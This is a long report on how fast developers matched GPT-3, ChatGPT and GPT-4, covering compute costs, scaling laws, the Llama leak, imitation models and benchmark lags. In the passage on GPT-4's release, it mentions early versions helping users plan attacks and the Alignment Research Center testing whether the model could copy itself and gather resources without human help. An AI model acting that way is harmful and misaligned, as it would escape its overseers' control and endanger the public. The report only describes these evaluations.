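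Software partly explains why the chips were busier. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers must divide it among hundreds and keep them from waiting for one another. OpenAI did not publish its tools for doing this. NVIDIA published its own, Megatron-LM, which began as the code for its enlarged 2019 version of GPT-2, and in April 2021 its researchers explained how to train across thousands of chips. Meta, AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience used Megatron-LM. The A100's larger memory also helped, because the model needed fewer chips, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from software.

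Electricity use gives a rough check. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, 433 for BLOOM and 324 for OPT, so OPT needed about a quarter of GPT-3's energy. Meta advertised that OPT had one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. That fraction happens to match the fall in cost, but part of the carbon reduction came from cleaner power.

A further saving arrived too late for Meta. In March 2022 DeepMind published the research behind Chinchilla, a model that outperformed Gopher with the same compute by being smaller and reading more text. The researchers fitted a formula for a model's prediction error L, given its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

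L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the middle term is about 0.06 and the last about 0.25. Most of the avoidable error thus came from too little text, and OpenAI would have done better with a smaller model and more data. Cottier calculated which combination needs the least compute to match GPT-3's total error, and got 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so this model would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. He estimated that the final run would cost $290,000 ($120,000 to $780,000) on chips that the developer owned. Equal prediction error does not guarantee equal scores on every task, but the estimate shows how quickly a published insight can lower the cost of catching up.

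Cottier also estimated how far skill can replace money. He adjusted the list price of the final run's computation for the developer's discount, the extra compute used on trials, and the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieved. Training GPT-3 would have cost about $0.8 million at Google's list price if A100s always ran at top speed. An elite laboratory that owned its chips (a 70% discount), reached 50% of top speed and spent as much on trials as on the final run would have paid about $1 million. A less experienced team that rented chips at a 37% discount, reached 30% of top speed and used five times the final run's compute in total might have paid about $8.6 million.

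From this he concluded that in May 2022 four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million). With only $2 million, perhaps three to seven laboratories in the world could have done it. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

EleutherAI trained increasingly large models in an effort to replicate GPT-3 and published the weights of each. Its GPT-Neo models had between one and four billion parameters, GPT-J had six billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion. NeoX gained more from worked examples in the prompt than GPT-3 versions of similar size, but it was clearly worse than the full GPT-3. Cottier's figures for NeoX's training compute range from about a sixth to a third of GPT-3's.

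The collective may have gone no further because it lacked the chips, and perhaps the skill, to do so. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, provided its chips for free in order to test the hardware and learn what customers would need. Sid Black, the main contributor to NeoX, told Cottier that with more chips the team probably could have replicated GPT-3, and later put the chance that it had the necessary skill at 40 to 50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because larger training runs bring problems the team had never faced, but he still put the chance above 20%. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said that experience with smaller models had helped a great deal and that the team "probably got a bit lucky" with NeoX after little testing.

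The other explanation is that EleutherAI chose not to build a model as large as GPT-3. A month after NeoX's release, DeepMind's formula implied that a 175-billion-parameter model was no longer worth building, which undercuts the case for calling NeoX a failed replication. By December 2022 Cottier himself thought EleutherAI could match GPT-3 with a far smaller model if it gathered enough text. The lack of a 175-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI after March 2022 is therefore weak evidence about its ability. For the period before that, a shortage of chips is the better explanation, based on Black's account.

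### What each withheld item cost the followers

OpenAI's paper disclosed GPT-3's architecture and its hyperparameters, which a developer otherwise has to find by trial runs. Cottier estimated that knowing the hyperparameters saved 8% (1 to 20%) of the total compute for a replication, or about $440,000 in a project like Meta's. EleutherAI, which could not afford its own search, adopted OpenAI's values. Cottier estimated the time saved at two weeks in one part of his study and a month in another.

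OpenAI withheld its training code. Cottier estimated that this delayed NeoX by two months (one to six) but OPT by only two weeks (one to six), because Meta had more engineers with more experience. EleutherAI also lacked a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one, which delayed it by an estimated four more weeks (one to ten). Its volunteers built the dataset they needed, the Pile, without funding, and Meta then used it.

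Together, the missing code and data delayed a volunteer group by about three months and a large company by a few weeks. Both delays were short compared with the 23-month lag. Withholding the weights mattered far more, because anyone without them had to pay for the computing again.

The weights also made the model cheaper to use. Cottier calculated that someone running BLOOM on rented chips could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. A capable computer science graduate would have needed perhaps three months to set it up.

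### The leading laboratories had the means but not the conviction

Meta's project took 78 days from start to trained model. It finished in January 2022, so it must have begun around October or November 2021, about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. For most of the 23 months, then, Meta was not building a copy. An earlier attempt would have taken longer and cost more, though, because better chips and tools became available in the meantime.

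Cottier found the same at the top laboratories. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that doing so might not have been a priority. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. DeepMind had been paying closer attention. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on the Gopher paper, said that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Gopher's seven months are therefore a poor guide to how fast a laboratory could respond if it had not already begun scaling up.

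Other labs had not been convinced that a bigger model would be reliably and usefully better. OpenAI had published evidence for this in January 2020, in a paper showing that prediction error falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. GPT-3 then showed how useful the improvement was. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

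He started from an estimate that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early (range five to 17), a weighted average of three very different figures. The average trend in training compute implied about 25 months (weighted 30%), a version that allowed for unusually large projects implied two (50%), and an offhand remark by one researcher implied 12 (20%). The direction of the effect is believable, since people inside the laboratories described it, but the size is close to a guess.

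Cottier also could not tell whether rivals responded to the GPT-3 paper, to the publicity that followed or to what they had heard privately. OpenAI's staff deliberately wrote a dry paper and published it without the usual blog post. Toby Shevlane, whose 2022 thesis examined how OpenAI released its models, found that public interest stayed very low for about six weeks. It surged in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. If this publicity persuaded rivals, giving people access to the model did more to start the race than publishing the method.

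### Four months and nine months of silence

OpenAI had also delayed announcing GPT-3. Cottier guessed that training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper, and that evaluation and writing needed about three of those months, which leaves about four months of delay. A member of OpenAI's staff confirmed to Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence, but added that a few months hardly counted. Waiting was also stressful, because another laboratory might have published first and taken the credit.

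DeepMind waited longer. By the same reasoning, Cottier estimated it could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Irving said DeepMind kept Gopher's weights, code and data private to limit the spread of systems that could cause harm. Cottier supposed it delayed the paper for the same reason, but nobody at DeepMind told him so.

He thought both delays probably slowed others significantly but did not estimate by how much. For GPT-3, four months of silence could have held back a laboratory that was waiting for proof by about four months at most, and DeepMind by less, since it had already started. Meta began its copy before the Gopher paper came out, so it did not need that paper as a reason to start. But if DeepMind had published nine months earlier, around March 2021, Meta might have started sooner.

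The lags are longer if counted from October 2019, when GPT-3 probably first existed, rather than from when the public learned of it seven months later. By that count, DeepMind took 14 months to build a better model, and researchers waited 31 months for OPT's weights.

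## ChatGPT and the Llama leak, 2022 to 2023: copies in weeks, and what they lacked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. It ran on a GPT-3.5 model, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Outsiders could only try to copy its behaviour, because OpenAI kept the training data secret and, unlike with GPT-3, did not disclose the architecture or training settings, as Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, a survey of attempts to match it.

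In March 2023 two university groups seemed to replicate ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars each. Both started from Llama, a Meta model whose weights had just leaked. Later tests found that the copies imitated ChatGPT's style much better than they reproduced its knowledge. Downloadable models first matched ChatGPT on broad tests about a year after its release.

### Seven days of controlled access

Meta announced Llama (then written LLaMA) on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), offered the weights case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence meant to "prevent misuse". Meta had released OPT-175B in much the same way nine months earlier, but Llama was more useful. The developers' paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat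 GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size and could run on a single chip.

Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that somebody posted a link to Llama's weights on the forum 4chan on 3 March. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another, so no single website could take it down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody asked Meta to add the link to Llama's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended the process. After the leak, 33 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, anyone could download a model that did better than GPT-3 on most tests.

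A leak of weights gives outsiders the result of a whole training run at once. The largest Llama took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or 1.7 times as much as GPT-3, estimating compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The leak did not include the training data or code, but that mattered less than usual, because Meta had used only public data and had described its methods in the paper. A leak also doesn't give outsiders the next model. Meta trained Llama 2 on 40% more text, and people with the old weights had to wait for Meta to release the new ones.

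Llama was also only a base model, but the further training that made it behave like ChatGPT turned out to be cheap.

### Alpaca: 52,000 examples for under $500

A Stanford group released Alpaca on 13 March, ten days after the leak. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Alpaca* how they made it:

1. They took 175 instructions, each with a good response, that people had written for an earlier project.
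2. They showed examples from this set to text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold through its API, and had it write more of the same kind. This produced 52,000 different instructions with responses, for less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama on these examples. This took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

The five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times, and concluded that the models behaved similarly. Futurism called Alpaca a "GPT clone" that cost only $600 and took it as a sign that OpenAI's software might be easy to replicate.

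The $600 excluded nearly all the computing. Fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours, while Meta had used 82,000 to pretrain the same model, about 3,400 times as many. It also excluded whatever OpenAI had spent on the model that wrote the examples. The tie came from only 179 comparisons, so Alpaca's true win rate could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%, even if the judges had been independent. Taori and colleagues admitted that their evaluation was limited in scale and diversity, and that Alpaca seemed to make things up more than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The team later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

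Alpaca is weak evidence of what the leak itself contributed. Its makers were academics, the people Meta had meant Llama for, and they asked Meta for guidance before publishing their own weights.

### Vicuna and the 90% claim

Vicuna followed on 30 March, built by a group of students and academics called LMSYS. They did not need to pay OpenAI for examples because ChatGPT users were already posting their conversations on a website called ShareGPT. LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these conversations and used them to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter Llama for a day on eight chips, which cost around $300.

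LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that its model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though a footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The group had put 80 questions to several chatbots and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to compare the answers in pairs and score each out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

That percentage is hard to interpret. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 704 points when comparing it with Alpaca, so the score depended on the opponent. The untuned Llama, a poor chatbot, still got 74% as many points as Vicuna. GPT-4 also rated Vicuna's answer worse than ChatGPT's on 55% of the questions. LMSYS later listed several biases of language models used as judges, including a preference for longer answers and possibly for their own.

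The group soon built a better test, Chatbot Arena. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated d points below another should win 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the contests that don't end in a tie. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)*, from May 2023, gave GPT-3.5 1155 points, Vicuna 1083 and a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca 904. At those ratings, GPT-3.5 should have lost about 40% of its untied contests with Vicuna and 19% of those with Alpaca. LMSYS described the gap between closed and open models as substantial.

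### Testing what the copies had learned

That same month, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a more thorough check, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained their own copies of ChatGPT so that they could vary one factor at a time. They used three base models (the full GPT-2 and the two smaller Llamas) and from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from ShareGPT.

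About 70 paid raters compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged roughly 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The researchers were also impressed at first, but then they ran standard tests of knowledge and programming and found that training on broad ChatGPT conversations had improved none of the scores and lowered some.

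The clearest results come from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at answering factual questions, while narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger Llama and ChatGPT.

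The raters had missed this because the copies looked right. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned Llama also did so 13% of the time, the copy trained on the most data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. Tuning also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters can see layout and tone at a glance, but checking the content takes expertise or time. The researchers had also removed programming questions because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the human test left out one of the subjects in which the copies were weak.

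Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much text mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Their experiments fit this account, since a larger base model helped and extra imitation data barely did. They also note that ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap, and that cleverer ways of using its outputs might work better.

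LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) supports the same conclusion with different models and questions. Llama 13B scored 2.6 out of 10 on a test of conversation, Vicuna 6.4 and GPT-3.5 7.9. On MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, they scored 47%, 52% and 70%. Fine-tuning had closed about 70% of the gap in conversation but only 22% of the gap in knowledge. The conversational gain was useful, because people want a chatbot that follows their instructions, but it didn't make Vicuna as capable as ChatGPT.

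Imitation has become far more effective since 2023, because large developers now apply it to their own strong base models, using more and better-chosen outputs that often include step-by-step reasoning.

### A year to match the first ChatGPT

| Model | Released | Months after ChatGPT | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 13 March 2023 | 3.4 | Tied with a related model, judged by its own authors |
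| Vicuna 13B | 30 March 2023 | 4 | 92% of ChatGPT's score, judged by GPT-4; 18 points behind on MMLU |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | 7.6 | Level on knowledge and school mathematics, far behind on code |
| Tulu 2 70B and Yi-34B-Chat | November 2023 | About 12 | Level in crowd votes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Just over 12 | Level or better on nearly every test, including code and crowd votes |

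Llama 2 is the earliest serious candidate for a model that matched ChatGPT. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that it scored 68.9% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and was just as close on school mathematics. Human raters preferred its answers on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT's on 32.5%, and called 31.5% a tie. But those prompts included no coding or reasoning, and Llama 2 was clearly weaker at programming, solving 30% of the problems on a standard test against GPT-3.5's 48%.

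LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (7 December 2023) rated Tulu 2 at 1105 points and Yi-34B-Chat at 1102, compared with 1106 for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 2 partly on the outputs of GPT models, the same kind of shortcut used for Alpaca, but started from Llama 2 70B, a far better base. Its success therefore fits the Berkeley group's explanation.

The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GPT-3.5 on seven tests. Mixtral scored higher on five, including programming (60.7% to 52.2%), and very slightly lower on the other two. By 22 December it also had 1121 points in the Arena, four more than the best version of GPT-3.5. December 2023 is therefore the safest end date, which makes the lag just over twelve months.

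All of these comparisons used later versions of ChatGPT than the November 2022 original. OpenAI kept updating the service, and the free version had run on a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, since March 2023, according to *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?* (2024). If the original was weaker than the later versions, the true lag was somewhat shorter than a year.

Anthropic, a closed rival, needed much less time. It released Claude in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. By early May, Claude was 69 points ahead of GPT-3.5 in the Arena, and it scored 75.6% on MMLU. So a company with its own base model took under four months to replicate ChatGPT, while weights that anyone could download took a year.

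Alpaca appeared 17 days after Meta announced Llama, and Vicuna 34 days after, but ChatGPT was already more than three months old by then. The few weeks suggested by headlines about cheap clones was roughly how long people took to add a conversational style to a base model somebody else had paid for.

### Why Meta dropped the restrictions

Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long argued that publishing models would draw in outside developers and help Meta catch up with its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg came to agree, according to The New York Times (2023), although the company's legal and policy teams resisted releasing the model that became Llama. Offering it only to approved researchers looks like a compromise.

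On 18 July Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The leak probably made that decision easier. Outsiders had spent four months improving Llama for free, as LeCun had predicted, and anyone determined to get the weights could do so despite the restrictions. But LeCun had made his argument before the leak, so Meta might have opened Llama 2 anyway. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that Zuckerberg defended openness that summer partly by arguing that the systems were still limited, and accepted that superintelligence would require a rethink. Meta held back one size of Llama 2 because it had not had time to test that model for dangerous behaviour.

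Between March and July, the noncommercial licence still bound law-abiding companies, but spammers could ignore it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that this was "the worst place of all", because the public was mostly shut out, but any malicious actor who looked for the model could get it.

Restricting weights to researchers is fragile because a single recipient can leak them. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Careful vetting reduces the risk of a leak, which still grows with each researcher approved.

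In a June letter to Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak predictable and asked how many people Meta had approved. Most of the abuse they described involved other models. The misuse of Llama they cited was people automating their Tinder conversations. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a closed environment on its own servers. Either would have let Meta cut off users who broke the rules, but an API would also have kept researchers from examining or retraining the weights, which was much of the reason for sharing them.

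## GPT-4, 2023 to 2024: matching a model whose design was secret

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after Stanford released Alpaca. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Anthropic was the first rival to clearly match GPT-4 across a broad set of tests, almost a year later. The first model with downloadable weights that was clearly as good came about 16 months after GPT-4's announcement.

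OpenAI published GPT-3's design but kept GPT-4's secret, so comparing how long outsiders took to match each model gives some idea of whether secrecy slows replication.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the usual network design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. It leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset make-up and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

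OpenAI did publish GPT-4's test scores, which gave rivals a target. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It scored 67.0% against 48.1% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 92.0% against 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K comparison slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage, because OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in the training data.

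OpenAI also revealed that it could forecast the result of a very large training run. It fitted a curve to smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The forecast for GPT-4, made shortly after the run began, was accurate. OpenAI did not give the constants, and it scaled its chart so that GPT-4's compute equalled 1, which hid the real amount. Rivals still learned that a run of this size was a fairly predictable investment, and doubt about this had held some of them back before GPT-3.

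*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated GPT-4's size from the chart. It arrived at about 17 trillion parameters if GPT-4 used all its weights for every token, and about 1.1 trillion if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. The two estimates differ 15-fold, so they were little help to anyone planning to replicate the model.

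According to the tracking page *GPT 4*, the news site Semafor reported ten days after the launch that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, citing eight people familiar with the story. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a summary by the software vendor Klu, gives the figures that later circulated: a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion training tokens, and about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has not confirmed them.

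The hardware figures are at least plausible. At top speed, 25,000 A100s would do about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times as much as GPT-3's, so the chips would have run at about a third of their top speed. That is between the 21% of top speed for GPT-3 and the 47% for OPT-175B. This check is weak because Epoch may have relied on the same leak.

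### 218 days between training and release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of training to August 2022. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the end of training 218 days before GPT-4's release.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that August, and eventually more than 50 of them probed the model. Early versions had few safeguards and would help users plan attacks or find websites selling illegal goods. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests and built classifiers to help detect misuse. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI (2023) reports that after six months of safety work, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden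 content. OpenAI also called its safeguards limited and brittle.

OpenAI worried that the launch of GPT-4 would itself speed up its competitors. Forecasters it consulted expected that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

### The first matches

Developers test their own models in different ways, so their published scores are a poor basis for dating when one model matched another. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the index, with a wide uncertainty range of 121.5 to 134.0. Epoch AI found that, before reasoning models arrived, the best score rose by only six points a year. One point therefore corresponded to about two months of progress, so a small error in a score can move the date of a match by about three months.

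Other comparisons supplement the index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports results on WeirdML, a test of difficult programming, starting with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Fortune (2024) summarises a review in which Nathan Benaich and collaborators compared several models with GPT-4o, a later and slightly stronger OpenAI model. Cloutier and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a reference.

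| Model and developer | Announced | Months after GPT-4 | Index score | Other tests | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 26 Feb 2024 | 11.5 | 121.1 | | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic | 4 Mar 2024 | 11.7 | 127.0 | Ahead on WeirdML | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google | 14 May 2024 (version tested) | 14.0 | 127.3 | Level with GPT-4o on some | Unknown |
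| Qwen2-72B, Alibaba (open weights) | 7 June 2024 | 14.8 | 125.7 | | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta (open weights) | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | 129.1 | Level on WeirdML | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 2, Mistral (open weights, non-commercial) | 24 July 2024 | 16.4 | 127.6 | | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-2, xAI | 13 Aug 2024 | 17.0 | 130.8 | Level with GPT-4o on some | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek (open weights) | 26 Dec 2024 | 21.5 | 133.1 | Nearly level with GPT-4o on mathematics, code and knowledge | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
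| Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba | 28 Jan 2025 | 22.5 | 133.5 | | Unknown |

Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead, the longest in the index's records. Epoch AI puts that lead at 352 days because it dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February; counting to the announcement on 4 March gives 356. No later model has led for more than 98 days. Claude 3 Opus was ahead by a single point, well within the uncertainty, but it also clearly outperformed GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark.

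Google has an earlier claim to matching GPT-4. In December 2023, nearly nine months after GPT-4's release, it announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, which it got by sampling 32 reasoned answers to each question. When tested the way OpenAI had tested GPT-4, with five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

Mistral's first attempt fell about five points short of GPT-4. xAI did not match GPT-4 until August, and its index score comes from a December version. In China, unusually, a downloadable model matched GPT-4 before a closed one did. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B tied GPT-4 in June 2024, scoring a quarter of a point lower, and the company's closed Qwen2.5-Max followed more than seven months later.

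The lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. OpenAI's June 2023 update scored 121.8, and Meta's Llama 3 70B met that lower standard on 18 April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's original launch. Lags on single tests show a similar spread. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), which relies largely on developers' own figures, finds that a Llama model took 13 months to match GPT-4 on HumanEval and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that a Qwen model took 18 months on MMLU.

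### 497 days behind, or 71

While others caught up, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, updated it in April 2024, and released GPT-4o in May. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, its index score of 129.05 was higher than those of several closed models, so its lag depends on which of those models it is measured from.

| Closed model | Released | Index score | Days until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
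| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 | 497 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 126.97 | 141 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.64 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.91 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | Not matched |

People who wanted the weights of a model with GPT-4's abilities had to wait 497 days, or 16.3 months. Someone planning defences against those abilities needs this figure. An investor judging Meta probably wants the 71-day figure, which measures how far Meta was behind the best model at its level on the day of release.

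The second figure is also much more fragile, because Llama beat GPT-4o by only 0.14 points, a meaningless margin. If Llama had scored slightly lower, the latest model it matched would have been the April GPT-4 Turbo, and the lag would have been 105 days. Users' votes on Chatbot Arena suggested a near tie in August 2024, when the best open-weight model was 0.5% behind the best closed one (Stanford HAI, 2026).

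For DeepSeek-V3, the lag also depends on the test. On Epoch's index, the most recent leading model it had passed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 189 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as the match for GPT-4o, released 227 days earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 9.8 months behind, because it only equalled Claude 3 Opus on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

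### Two attempts at a general answer

In November 2024, Time reported on a study by Epoch AI, led by Ben Cottier, who had earlier investigated GPT-3. The researchers compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They concluded that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months behind the first GPT-4. They thought this lag gave policymakers and laboratories time to assess new capabilities before they appeared in models anyone could download.

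That view was soon out of date. Time magazine had suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, might shrink the gap. DeepSeek-V3 did so seven weeks later, with less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. When Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, it only equalled DeepSeek-V3 on the index. Compute had been a good guide to ability, but judging DeepSeek-V3 by its compute would have placed it well behind GPT-4. Later studies based on the index give shorter average lags, partly because they use a more lenient test of equality.

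Cloutier and colleagues argued in August 2026 that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers solve each set and move on. They divided it into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose different tests for each. They ran most of the tests themselves, which avoids the problem of developers' own scores. For the first era they used GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). On each test they set the era's best result to 100 and scaled the others to it, then averaged the four:

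composite = ¼ × Σ (100 × model's result ÷ best result)

For example, if the best model solved 90% of a test's problems, a model that solved 45% would get 50 points for that test. The composite scores were 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 39.9 for Llama 2 70B, 86 for Llama 3.1 405B, 94.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o. Composites from different eras can't be compared.

One analysis found that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a lag of 16 to 17 months counting from March 2023. The equivalent lag was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 to 6 months in the era of agents, which the analysis describes as a halving each time.

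The first of those figures is probably too long. Mixtral had beaten GPT-3.5 on most tests by December 2023, and Llama 3 70B was well ahead of GPT-3.5 on Epoch's index by April 2024. Llama 3.1 405B also scored ten points above the target, so an open model that Cloutier and colleagues did not include may have reached it earlier. If the first lag was nine to thirteen months, the lags still shrank, but they did not halve each time. The first figure also measures the lag behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about the original GPT-4, which was already on sale when Llama 2 came out.

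Slow progress at the frontier helps explain why followers closed the gap in 2024. OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster, while it worked on reasoning models.

### Why it took a year

Compute best explains when other companies matched GPT-4. Llama 2, released in July 2023, used 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's total, and scored 113 on the index. A year later Meta used 47 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, which surpassed GPT-4. Mistral's February 2024 model used half of GPT-4's compute and fell short, but its July model used about as much as GPT-4 and matched it. Both companies also improved their data and methods between models, so compute does not explain all of the improvement.

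Qwen2-72B tied with GPT-4 using a seventh of its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, 22 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell about threefold a year. The estimate rests on one pair of models and one index, and later developers could also train on text that GPT-4 had written. Still, it suggests that a developer who couldn't afford that much compute could wait until less was needed.

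The leaked hardware figures imply 54 to 60 million chip-hours. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, the final run would have cost roughly $54 million to $120 million, compared with Cottier's figure of $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Google and Meta could afford that, but they also needed the chips. GPT-4's training would have taken more than six years on the 992 A100s that Meta used for OPT. We can't tell from these figures whether a company kept its training run small because it couldn't buy enough chips or because it wouldn't pay for them.

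Staff who changed employers probably shortened the lag. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind. Such people bring practical knowledge that no paper contains. But Anthropic's founders had left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they brought experience with GPT-3 and not the new design. Nobody has measured how many months these moves saved.

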